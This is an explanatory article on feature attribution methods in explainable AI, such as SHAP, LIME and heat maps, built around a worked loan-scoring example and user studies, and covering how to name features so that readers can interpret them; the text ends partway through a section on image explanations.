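# Attribution explanations in machine learning: naming the features that drive a prediction

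## What an attribution explanation says and how it is shown

An attribution explanation lists the pieces of information that went into one prediction of a machine-learning model and gives each a number for how far it raised or lowered the result. A bank may want one when its model rates a customer as risky, or a hospital when its model raises an alarm about a patient. Attribution belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, a field that aims to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, class most XAI techniques as post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after a model has been trained. Many of these techniques don't require access to the model's internals, because an analyst can work from the inputs and the predictions they produce.

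A model in this sense is a rule that turns inputs into an output, the prediction. A computer fits the rule to past data, and the rule may contain millions of numbers, so that nobody can read off why it gave a certain answer. A much smaller model is enough to see what an explanation consists of. Suppose that a lender rates loan applicants with this formula, in which a higher score means a higher risk:

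risk score = 50 + 10 × late payments − 0.5 × (income in thousands − 40) + 5 × late payments × renter

"Renter" is 1 for people who rent and 0 for everyone else. One applicant has 2 late payments, an income of 30 thousand and a rented flat, and scores 50 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 85. For comparison the lender uses a reference applicant with no late payments and an income of 40 thousand, who does not rent and scores 50. An attribution explanation of the 85 has to account for the 35 points between them:

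| Feature | Applicant's value | Reference value | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | +25 |
| Renter | yes | no | +5 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | +5 |
| Risk score | 85 | 50 | +35 |

A feature is one piece of the input, here a column in the lender's data. The feature value is what that column contains for this person, and the attribution score is the signed number in the last column. Each score here is a Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could switch from their reference values to their actual ones. The calculation is in a later section. Only the last term of the formula is hard to assign, because its 10 points arise from late payments and renting together. The method splits them evenly between the two. The three scores sum to the whole difference of 35, and scores with this property are called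 additive.

### Reading one line

The line "late payments = 2: +25 points" starts with the feature's name, which is too short to tell a reader whether a bill paid one day late counts, or how many years back the lender looks. Next comes the feature value, 2. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, asks readers not to confuse the feature value with the Shapley value, which is easy to do because both numbers appear beside the same name. Here the 2 is a fact about the applicant, and the explanation method produces the 25.

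The plus sign means that this value raised the prediction relative to the reference, not that increasing the feature would raise it further. Income has a plus in the table, yet in the formula each additional thousand of income lowers the risk score by half a point. That −0.5 is a coefficient, and Mumuni and Mumuni describe how its sign shows whether a linear model's output rises or falls as the feature grows. The attribution score multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the applicant's income and the reference: −0.5 × (30 − 40) = +5. Earning less would therefore raise the applicant's risk score, despite the plus beside "income". Molnar warns against the same misreading for models of every kind.

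Attribution scores cannot be read as shares of the difference when their signs differ. In the loan example all three scores are positive, and the share for late payments would be 25/35, or about 71 per cent. Molnar gives the example of an apartment that a model prices at €300,000, which is €10,000 below the average prediction. The park nearby contributes €30,000, the area of 50 square metres €10,000, the second floor nothing, and the ban on cats −€50,000. The cat ban's share of the difference would be 500 per cent. The total of −€10,000 also doesn't show that amounts several times as large nearly cancelled out.

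In the loan example, attribution scores are measured in points of risk score. Many models predict a probability instead, and their attribution scores are often in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. SHAP is a family of methods and software that calculates Shapley values for model predictions. According to the documentation of its *waterfall plot*, it uses log-odds by default for XGBoost classifiers, a popular type of model built from decision trees. A score of +1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but one of 95 per cent only to 98. In hospital research, *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* calculated its scores on the models' output before a final step that corrected the probabilities. A surgeon therefore could not subtract one of those scores from a patient's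 corrected risk and get a meaningful number.

The reference is usually missing from the line. Here, "+25" is measured against an applicant with no late payments. For the apartment, the reference was the average prediction over all apartments. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, ask "Compared to what?" and list common answers, including an input of all zeros, the population mean and cases drawn from the training data. Written in full, the line would read: compared with an applicant who has no late payments, earns 40 thousand and does not rent, this applicant's 2 late payments raised the model's risk score by 25 points.

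### Charts, heat maps and lists

Few people would read a page of such sentences, so the software draws a picture, and each type of picture leaves something out. The simplest is the signed bar chart, which has one bar per feature, pointing right for a plus and left for a minus. It makes features easy to compare but omits the starting and final scores, so the same bars of 25, 5 and 5 would fit an applicant whose score had gone from 10 to 45.

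Bar charts are also the usual display for LIME, as *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) describes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of one input and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. These scores do not sum to the difference from a baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to verify that the explanation is complete. LIME's and SHAP's bar charts look alike, but only SHAP's scores can pass the addition test that the loan table passes.

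A waterfall chart also shows the starting value and the final prediction. SHAP's version starts at the bottom with the average prediction over a set of background cases, and each row moves the total right in red or left in blue until it reaches the prediction for the case being explained. Feature values appear in grey beside the names. By default the chart has at most ten rows and merges the least important features into one, so for a model with two hundred features, that row may combine many small scores.

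Each level in a waterfall chart is a running total of averages, not a stage that the model went through, although the steps look like stages. With the loan scores, the chart would climb from 50 to 55 for income, to 60 for renting and to 85 for late payments. But the formula gives 55, not 60, to a person who earns 30 thousand, rents and has no late payments. CRAN's *SHAP Visualizations*, a package for R, also draws force plots, which show the same steps in a single horizontal band where the positive and negative scores meet at the prediction.

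Attribution explanations for images are commonly shown as heat maps, which colour each pixel or region by its score. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, trace one early version to a method that covers parts of an image with grey squares and measures how the prediction changes. A bright patch over a dog's head shows that the prediction was sensitive to that region, but not whether the ears, the fur or the outline mattered. Heat maps also usually show no numbers.

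For text, SHAP gives a score to every token (a word or a piece of one), and the software shades the words accordingly. A reader may join a few dark words into a phrase, although each score belongs to a single token. The display itself can also go wrong. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) studies how SHAP and LIME displays render in languages written from right to left.

The most compressed form is a ranked list of reasons, such as "late payments; renting; income", which suits a letter to a customer. The list omits the size and sign of each attribution, so the reader cannot tell that late payments count five times as much as renting. Renting and income tie at +5, but one has to be listed first. Features that lowered the risk are usually left out because they are not reasons for a high score.

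### One case or all cases, and features or something else

The explanations so far have been local, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all cases. The two can rank features differently and both be correct. In the loan example, a second applicant might have no late payments, an income of 100 thousand and no rented home. The formula gives 20 for this applicant, and the whole difference of −30 from the same reference is due to income. A common global measure is the average size of a feature's scores, ignoring their signs. Over these two applicants, that average is 17.5 for income, 12.5 for late payments and 2.5 for renting. Income therefore ranks first globally, even though it has little effect on the first applicant's prediction.

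A SHAP summary plot keeps more of the detail. In the plot in *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment*, a study of substances in spinal fluid, each dot is one observation. Its horizontal position shows the attribution score and its colour shows the feature value. The features are ordered by the average size of their scores. Other global methods are not built from scores for single predictions. The five methods in *XAI-Arena* (2026) include partial dependence plots, which show how predictions change along one feature, and permutation importance, which measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy. A feature can have large effects on predictions but add little to accuracy, so it can rank high by SHAP and low by permutation importance.

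Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution. Feature attribution scores the model's inputs, data attribution scores the training examples it learned from, and component attribution scores parts of the model, such as neurons or layers. The most direct way to score a training example is to delete it, retrain the model and record what changes. This takes a lot of computation, but the scores help to find mislabelled data. In the loan case, the training data would be earlier borrowers, and the components would be the terms of the formula. For the applicant, the terms score 20, 5 and 10 points, while the features score 25, 5 and 5, because the term that joins late payments and renting belongs to neither feature alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three fields use much the same techniques (removing things, taking gradients, fitting linear approximations) and differ mainly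 in what they score.

Attribution is a narrow kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the prediction. For example, with no late payments, the applicant would have scored 55, a drop of 30 points rather than the 25 given by attribution. The two numbers need not be equal, because the attribution score averages over situations in which the applicant does and does not yet rent, while the counterfactual holds renting fixed. Molnar warns about this under the heading "Shapley values are not counterfactuals". An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the counterfactual explanation.

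An example-based explanation would instead show the applicant similar past borrowers and what the model predicted for them. A rule explanation would give a condition that covers this case and others like it, for instance that every renter with at least 2 late payments and an income below 50 thousand scores above 75. This rule is true of the formula and easy to check, but it does not divide the 35 points among the features.

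### From game theory to standard software

The mathematics comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper "A value for n-person games", which showed how to divide a joint payoff among players who had contributed unequally. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds across all possible orders of joining the group. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in papers of 2010 and 2014, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. They treated features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Exact calculation needs every possible combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so the 2014 paper estimated the values from random samples. Molnar writes in the companion chapter *SHAP* that the method did not become very popular.

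Image researchers were meanwhile producing heat maps by other methods, using gradients in 2013 and the grey squares in 2014. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016. It worked on any model, and it gave a short list of features because the linear model behind it kept only a few. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP in 2017. Molnar calls it basically a new way to estimate Shapley values, which is a fair description of the numbers it produces, but Lundberg and Lee also brought LIME and several other methods under one theory. Shapley values came into wide use with that paper.

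*From XAI to Stories* (January 2026) describes SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted methods for explaining finished models. The available counts mostly support this, though they come from small or particular samples. Of 15 language-technology experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 had used SHAP-based methods, 7 LIME and 6 gradient-based ones. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, that 118 firms answered. Among those that used AI, 81 per cent used some explanation method, with feature importance (72 per cent) and SHAP (64 per cent) the most popular.

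Most of the counts come from health research, and they are more mixed. SHAP was the most used method in the user studies covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), with 17 uses against 7 for Grad-CAM, a heat-map method. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues (2026) found specific explanation methods in 22 of 65 studies, 21 with SHAP and one with LIME. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, found that only 16 of 169 studies reported any such method, and 7 of those used SHAP. SHAP is the usual choice of medical researchers who explain their models, but most studies in the last two reviews had no dedicated explanation method.

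Many of the medical explanations also aren't what a patient or doctor would ask for. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, covers 64 studies that used an explanation method. These studies usually gave a global ranking of features instead of explaining the prediction for one patient.

Scientists also use the scores to look for new hypotheses. A literature search in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that did this, 39 of them with SHAP. SHAP's share is probably too high because "SHAP" was one of the search terms.

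### What the list leaves open

Even when the loan table is correct and clearly drawn, its reader needs to know what the applicant was compared with. If the reference applicant also had 2 late payments, but earned 40 thousand and did not rent, late payments would score zero and renting would score 10, even though the model and the applicant were the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude from choices like this one that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and want authors to report their assumptions along with the scores.

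It is also unclear which property of the feature affected the prediction. The documentation of SHAP's waterfall chart uses the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowered the predicted chance, which looks odd because investment profits do not usually suggest a low income. A second chart, covering many people, shows that small gains lowered the prediction more than no gain at all. The gain apparently counted against this person because it was small, but a reader cannot learn that from the line "capital gain = 2,174". With the loan formula, a reader can look up that every late payment counts, and counts for more if the applicant rents, but a model with millions of weights has no such formula to consult.

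A score also doesn't show whether a feature causes anything outside the model. The +25 describes how the lender's formula responds to late payments, and it would be the same if late payments had no influence on whether people repay. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Even so, writers easily slip into causal language. The spinal-fluid study, for example, describes a negative SHAP value as a "risk-reducing (protective) effect", but the value means only that the model gave that person a lower probability of impairment.

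## Choosing and naming the features in a table of data

The features in an attribution explanation are usually the columns that the model receives, which can look quite different from what people wrote on a form. In the loan table, "renter: yes" is easy to read because the example is simple. In a working system, the same fact goes through several steps before it reaches the model, and each step can make the explanation harder to read.

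### From the form to the model

Suppose the lender's application form asks about housing and offers the answers "rents", "owns" and "lives with family". Some applicants leave the question blank. Many models cannot handle a blank, so the lender's software fills it in, for instance with the most common answer among earlier borrowers. This is called imputation. If the applicant had skipped the question and most earlier borrowers rented, the model would receive "rents", and the explanation would list +5 for renting even though the applicant never gave that answer.

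Many models also accept only numbers, so the software turns the single answer into three yes-or-no columns, housing_rents, housing_owns and housing_family, with a 1 in one and a 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used US census data in which this step turned 12 readable columns into 106. Scoring each column separately would have given a person's occupation 15 scores, nearly all for jobs the person does not have.

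Developers often scale the columns next, shifting and stretching them so that each has an average of 0 and a similar spread, which helps some models to learn. If 40 per cent of earlier borrowers rent, the scaled housing_rents column contains 1.22 for a renter. Developers also combine columns. The last term of the loan formula could become a column, late_x_rents, with the value 2 × 1 = 2. An explanation taken straight from these columns would contain the lines "housing_rents = 1.22: 0" and "late_x_rents = 2: +10", and a reader would have to work out that renting raised this applicant's score.

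*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that keeps track of these steps and reverses them for the reader. The software distinguishes four forms of the same data: the original record, the form the model needs, the form the explanation method needs and the form people should see. For example, a block of houses in California may be recorded as latitude 37.7 and longitude −122.5. The model receives a yes-or-no column called neighborhood_is_oceanview. The explanation method receives a single column for the neighbourhood, because changing the yes-or-no columns separately could put a block in two neighbourhoods or in none. The reader sees "Oceanview (San Francisco)".

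### Seven properties of a feature

Researchers often call such features "interpretable", usually without defining the term. For *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues searched 19 conferences and journals and found 106 machine-learning papers that used the term or an equivalent. Only 30 defined it, even briefly, and only one had measured interpretability with users. Their taxonomy splits the idea into separate properties, illustrated with an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

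| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | No codes that the reader doesn't know | Colour is blue | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording most natural to the reader | Colour | Colour is blue |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity people can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | A believable link to what the model predicts | Horsepower | Colour |
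| Abstract concept | A familiar idea built from several measurements | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | A clear path back to the raw data | Yearly miles travelled | Quality |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recompute the value | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |

The column x12 is a computed number that predicts speed well, so it suits the model, but a reader can't learn anything from its name. "Colour is blue" uses ordinary words, but people would describe the car's colour as "blue", not "colour is blue: true". "Horsepower" is plain and obviously related to speed, but the imaginary model learned from normalised values, so a developer who wants to know what it received needs "normalised horsepower" instead. "Yearly miles travelled" can be traced to the mileage records, but it could mean a total, an average or a trend.

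Many drivers would probably disagree with how Zytek and colleagues classify some features, such as "normalised horsepower" as human-worded and "colour is blue" as not understandable. The researchers based the taxonomy on their experience in five fields, and no panel of readers rated the car features.

Developers and theorists mostly need features as the model uses them. The taxonomy has three further properties for such features: they can be predictive, accepted by the model without an error, and in the exact form the model expects. People who make decisions with a model, and people affected by those decisions, need features that are readable, human-worded and understandable. The remaining four properties can be useful to anybody. A person checking a model for fairness may want either kind of feature, depending on whether the question is about how the model works or how it affects people.

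The *Pyreal* researchers tested part of this division on 94 people, who rated explanations of house prices and school results from 1 (not at all useful) to 5. Among participants with no background in property, those with little data experience gave the plain-language explanations an average of 3.06 and the explanations that used the model's own columns 2.40. Those with more data experience preferred the model's columns, by 3.01 to 2.73. Among people who had worked in real estate, the averages were close, at 2.88 and 2.72, and some of them misread even the plain-language version. Each row described a block of houses, but one participant thought it described a single house and didn't understand why it had 190 bedrooms.

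Another 20 people saw the two versions side by side. The less experienced chose the plain one in 110 of 120 pairs, and the more experienced chose it in 61 of 80, so data experts may prefer plain names when they can compare. Both studies recorded how useful people found the explanations, but not whether they understood them.

### Getting back to plain names

The safest fix is to undo the scaling in the display, so that it shows "rents" instead of 1.22, or an income of 30 thousand instead of −0.5. The attribution score stays the same because it measures a change in the prediction. A coefficient, however, depends on the feature's units. In Patel's set-up, a LIME score is a slope per standard deviation of the feature, so anyone who restores the original units has to convert the slope too.

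When a category is coded as several columns, the display can add their scores and show them as one feature. If the three housing columns score +2, +2 and +1, it can show "housing: rents, +5". The total stays correct because the scores are additive. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation without this merging could list the same fact twice, crediting a non-smoker's low cancer risk both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0. Unmerged codes also produce strange wording, such as "their techsupport category is not No" in a sample explanation from *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, 2026). But adding scores can hide what the model uses, since columns that score +8 and −8 sum to zero even though the model relies heavily on both.

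Binning replaces a number with a range. A patch of forest at 3,179 metres is "medium" if a developer divides the scale into equal widths, and "subalpine" if the divisions follow ecological zones. Zytek and colleagues prefer the second kind because foresters already think in zones, and social workers in infants, toddlers and teenagers. Binning loses precision, though. A patch at 3,123 metres is also subalpine, so a reader cannot see that the model may treat the two patches differently. Binning values only for display doesn't change the attribution scores, but binning them before the calculation does. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, it moved age from first to fifth place.

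Marking filled-in values makes an explanation more faithful but slightly more cluttered. Operators of a satellite-monitoring tool asked for these marks after they had confused filled-in readings with real ones. Linking a feature to its raw data is also useful, but its drawback is less obvious. Doctors predicting complications after heart surgery got more out of the pulse curve than out of "mean(pulse)". But if the curve has a sudden spike, a doctor may take it for the reason behind the prediction, even though the model received only the average.

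Combining columns into an abstract concept carries the greatest risk. Teachers of online courses find "participation" more useful than separate counts of video hours and homework attempts. But Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could just as easily include race in "socioeconomic factors", and readers of the explanation would not learn that race had raised a predicted risk of reoffending. Some combinations, such as late_x_rents with its +10, also cannot be split without an extra assumption.

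Other columns are hard to put into plain words. Few people know what gamma-glutamyl transferase is, however it is labelled. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that lets readers influence which features the model uses. About 30 people rated how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on phone customers who switch company and one on the bodily signs of smoking. The researchers shortlisted the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five most understandable. In the smoking dataset, age and weight replaced two blood tests.

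The model with understandable features was about as accurate as one with the five most informative features (75.5 against 75.4 per cent for smoking, averaged over smokers and non-smokers). Limiting the model to five features reduced accuracy more, since an untuned model with all 24 reached about 83 per cent on the same data. In side-by-side choices, 60 people picked the explanation with understandable features 185 times out of 300 for phone customers and 200 out of 300 for smoking. When 59 others rated the explanations one at a time, the ratings did not differ significantly. Rossberg and colleagues note that the rating scale is unvalidated and the sample small, so the side-by-side preference is the firmer result, though it does not prove that people understood those explanations better.

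### Child-welfare screening

The taxonomy grew largely out of a year's work with a county in Colorado, which *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Teams of social workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. They spend five to ten minutes on a case, mostly weighing signs of danger against signs of safety. The county was introducing a model that estimates the likelihood that a child will have to leave home within two years and converts it into a risk score from 1 to 20. The model uses 461 features in a linear regression, a type of model that researchers often describe as interpretable in itself.

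Nineteen screeners first tried the score alone on past cases. They tended to disregard it when it contradicted their own judgement, and wanted to know where it came from. The researchers then built several displays to explain it, and 13 screeners tested them on real case descriptions with synthetic feature values. The screeners called a list of SHAP scores helpful in 91.8 per cent of 73 case reviews, compared with 20.5 per cent for the next most popular display.

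Most of the remaining confusion came from the features. The display listed more than 400 of them, many with scores at or near zero. The child's age appeared as a number and as a series of yes-or-no age groups, so one age line could have a long bar while another had none. The features were worded as in the database, for example "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One screener asked for positive statements such as "no perpetrator named".

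The researchers fixed all of these problems. They showed ten features by default, merged the age columns by adding their scores, and changed "child has siblings: False" to "child does not have siblings". Screeners say "factor" where developers say "feature", and a "positive" contribution sounds to them like good news even though it raises the risk. The display therefore used the terms "risk factors" and "protective factors".

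The explanation showed that two missing parental birth dates had lowered a child's risk score considerably, and a screener objected, "I can't imagine [that] is protective". Rewording the line would not help, because the feature was easy to understand but had no believable link to the child's safety. The link may arise because records are sparse for families who have had little contact with the authorities, but *Sibyl* does not establish this. If so, the feature would predict well and still be a poor reason for leaving a child at home. The county could investigate the link or retrain the model without the column, but hiding the line would only make the explanation less faithful.

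The study does not show how the displays affected the quality of decisions. The feature values were synthetic, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with, and the findings rest on what the screeners reported.

In the other fields, the features were often too far removed from the raw data. For example, security analysts had a model that flagged infected computers by features such as the number of failed look-ups of internet addresses. They needed the log entries behind that number because they had to inspect the addresses.

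### When the label is wrong

The screeners could object to the line about birth dates because they could see what it referred to. A wrong label is harder to catch, because explanation software often takes its feature names from a list in column order, and if two names are swapped, the scores still add up to the same total.

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, tested whether people would notice errors in a dataset. He took the California housing data and swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features for predicting prices, and the number of households, one of the least important. He also replaced the median income in a quarter of the records with house values above 200,000 dollars. After the swap, latitude still ranked high but "longitude" seemed not to matter, a clue to the error because this makes little sense for a location. Participants examined the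 altered and unaltered data with LIME and SHAP and said whether they could detect errors.

Two of 21 participants found one of the planted faults using SHAP, and one did using LIME. Most participants still rated their understanding of the model, its plausibility and their confidence in it as high.

The sample is too small for precise conclusions. Two out of 21 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 1 to 30 per cent, and a difference of one person is not enough to rank SHAP above LIME. Fourteen of the participants were computer science students, and none took part as an expert on Californian housing. Weber also had no group that searched for the faults without explanations, so the survey cannot show whether the tools helped a little, made no difference or gave false reassurance. It does show that people can be confident after seeing plausible charts even when a label is wrong.

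Showing each feature's value next to its name is a simple safeguard against mislabeling. If the labels for late payments and income were swapped in the loan table, the scores would still sum to 35, but "late payments = 30" would look odd to a loan officer.

### When the name is part of the input

Most models for tables receive only numbers, so a developer can rename a column in the display without affecting any prediction. But language models read the column names along with the values, so renaming a column can change their predictions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Variable names provide priors*. They gave five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, up to 100 solved examples from each of 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict further cases.

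With only five examples, correct column names raised the median R² by 0.34 compared with the same numbers without names. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) Names from the right field attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.05, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04, because the models could learn most of what they needed from the numbers.

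Ma and colleagues ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of the names. A beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does, but they used examples in which the two were equal, so the numbers gave no way to tell them apart. Then they swapped the two names and changed nothing else. Across 25 tasks of this type, the predictions shifted towards the roles implied by the names in 92 per cent of 2,500 comparisons, and the predicted relation reversed in 69 per cent. Even when all five examples contradicted the names, the predictions moved only part of the way towards the examples.

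The tasks were small, with at most 30 features, and none involved attribution scores. Still, they make the line "late payments = 2: +25" harder to interpret if a language model produced the risk score. The 25 points could reflect the number 2, the model's general knowledge about people who pay late, or both. A developer who changes "late payments" to "missed bills" in the prompt to make the explanation friendlier also changes the input, and may get a different score.

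### Naming the features of the loan model

The cases above suggest an order of work for anyone who has to name features, shown here with the loan model.

1. Find out what each column contains from the code that fills it, not from its label. Here "late payments" might turn out to mean bills paid more than 30 days late in the past two years.
2. Merge columns that carry the same fact and add their scores. The three housing columns become one line.
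3. Write a name that includes the unit and the period, restore the original value, and phrase yes-or-no features as statements. Mark any value that the software filled in.
4. Keep a record of which columns and which arithmetic lie behind each displayed line, so that a developer can get back to the model's version.
5. Check that the scores still sum to 35 and that every value is possible for its name.
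6. Ask a few of the intended readers to put each line into their own words, and to point out any that they find hard to believe.

| Column and value in the model | Line shown to the reader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| late_24m = 2 | Bills paid more than 30 days late in the past two years: 2 (reference: 0) | +25 |
| housing_rents = 1.22 | Rents their home (reference: does not rent) | +5 |
| income_scaled = −0.5 | Yearly income before tax: 30 thousand (reference: 40 thousand) | +5 |

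If a language model does the scoring, the new names should appear only in the display, and the prompt should keep the old ones. A lender that also wants to change the prompt should test the change as it would test a new model.

The last step may reveal a problem like the one with the birth dates. A loan officer might understand "rents their home" and still doubt that it should count against an applicant. The lender then has to look into how renters repay their loans, or reconsider the feature, particularly if it must give refused applicants its reasons.

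## Naming what mattered in an image, a text or inside a network

A lender's table has column names, even if they are poor ones, but a photograph or a letter has none. An image model receives a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, and a language model receives tokens. Software can score these pieces as it scores late payments, but few readers could use the result. A line such as "pixel 112 across, 87 down, green = 143: +0.002" may be correct, but the same pixel can lie on a bird's eye in one photograph and on a cloud in the next. A score for a token such as "ing" is just as hard to interpret.

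### Units for images and text

For images, the usual remedy is to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions, called superpixels, and give each region one score. A photograph of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, but fifty regions may cover it, and a reader can call one of them "the bird's head". Because the borders follow colour, a region can also contain half a wing and some sky.

For text, the features can be tokens, words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose these units themselves. In its example, GPT-4o mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, which is raw, and the customer wants steak well done. The model correctly answers no.

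To explain that answer, the tool removes random combinations of units from the text, queries the model ten times about each altered text and records how often it still answers no. It uses these shares to estimate a Shapley value for each unit. The description's seven sentences allow 128 combinations, but its hundred or so words allow more than 10³⁰, so the tool could try only a tiny sample of them if the units were words.

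When the text was divided into sentences, the two with the highest scores were the one about the chef's steak tartare and the one in which the customer rejects raw meat. But the first sentence also mentions a trip to France, so the user couldn't tell from its score whether the model had used the fact that tartare is the only dish. The user therefore made "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" separate units, and both contributed strongly. Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the scores support only the weaker claim that the answer depended on those phrases.

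People who pick the units can also pick ones that support the explanation they expect. As a safeguard, the tool deletes the units one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures how fast the model's answer changes. It counts deleted words rather than units, because a long unit could otherwise look more important than it is. On this measure, the explanation improved from 0.77 to 0.96 when the user switched to phrases.

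In a study by Boyle and colleagues, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used the tool to make explanations for five types of task. Four other specialists then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods. Averaged over the tasks, they found the human-made explanations most helpful in 64 per cent of comparisons. They chose MExGen, which starts with large units and splits only the highest-scoring one, in 28 per cent, and PartitionSHAP in 8 per cent. Each judge saw ten sets, so the percentages are based on about forty choices, and the study did not test whether the judges understood the model better. Users without machine-learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among experienced users.

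### Where, but not what

Better units make an explanation easier to read, but even a neatly outlined image region marks only a place, like the bright patch over a dog's head described earlier. Unlike "income = 30", it does not name a property, so a reader can't tell whether the prediction depended on the colour, shape or texture of what is there.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The heat map is brightest on the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the network responded to the red, the shape of the stripe or both, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Heat maps for other species also nearly always highlighted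 the head or upper body, so they did little to show how the network told one species from another.

The same thing happens with a network that estimates people's ages. Its heat maps highlight the eyes of a small child, a young adult and a person over 60. A closer analysis of the network suggested that the reasons were large irises for the child, visible whites and eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the person over 60.

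In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out that heat maps, which they call saliency maps, cannot highlight contrast or lighting, because these are properties of the whole image. A map also cannot mark a feature that is missing. When their network failed to recognise a horse or a cat, the map usually highlighted very little, and the reader had to guess what the network would have needed to recognise the animal.

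### What readers took from heat maps

Readers might still work out for themselves what mattered by looking at the highlighted part of the image. Several studies of older image networks tested whether they could.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in others random words replaced some or all of the captions. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions, which a network could classify accurately only if it had relied on the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, all the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

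Fifty people recruited online then looked at heat maps from two of the networks and rated the importance of the picture and the caption from 1 to 10. They rated the more important one higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study compared two heat-map methods, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not.

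Alqaraawi and colleagues instead asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar images with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw heat maps for those images. Participants who saw heat maps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and people in all groups did poorly on the images that the network got wrong.

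Heat maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed what they thought the network was sensitive to. Parts that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9 per cent of the properties listed by people who saw maps and 54.6 per cent of those listed by people who did not. For horses, people who saw maps mentioned colour and background less often. If a network depends on colour, a heat map could therefore lead people to overlook it, although Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this happened.

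*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether people can name a property from a highlighted region. The researchers invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape also correlated with the type of animal. The researchers altered one property at a time and confirmed that their network relied most on the legs, then on colour and then on shape, while the background had no consistent effect.

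Participants had to say which of five properties were relevant to the network. One group saw images sorted by the network's output. Another saw counterfactual images, which changed gradually until the network's answer changed. The third saw rows of images with highlighted regions, where each row stood for a pattern that software had found inside the network. These rows differed from heat maps of single predictions but left readers with the same puzzle.

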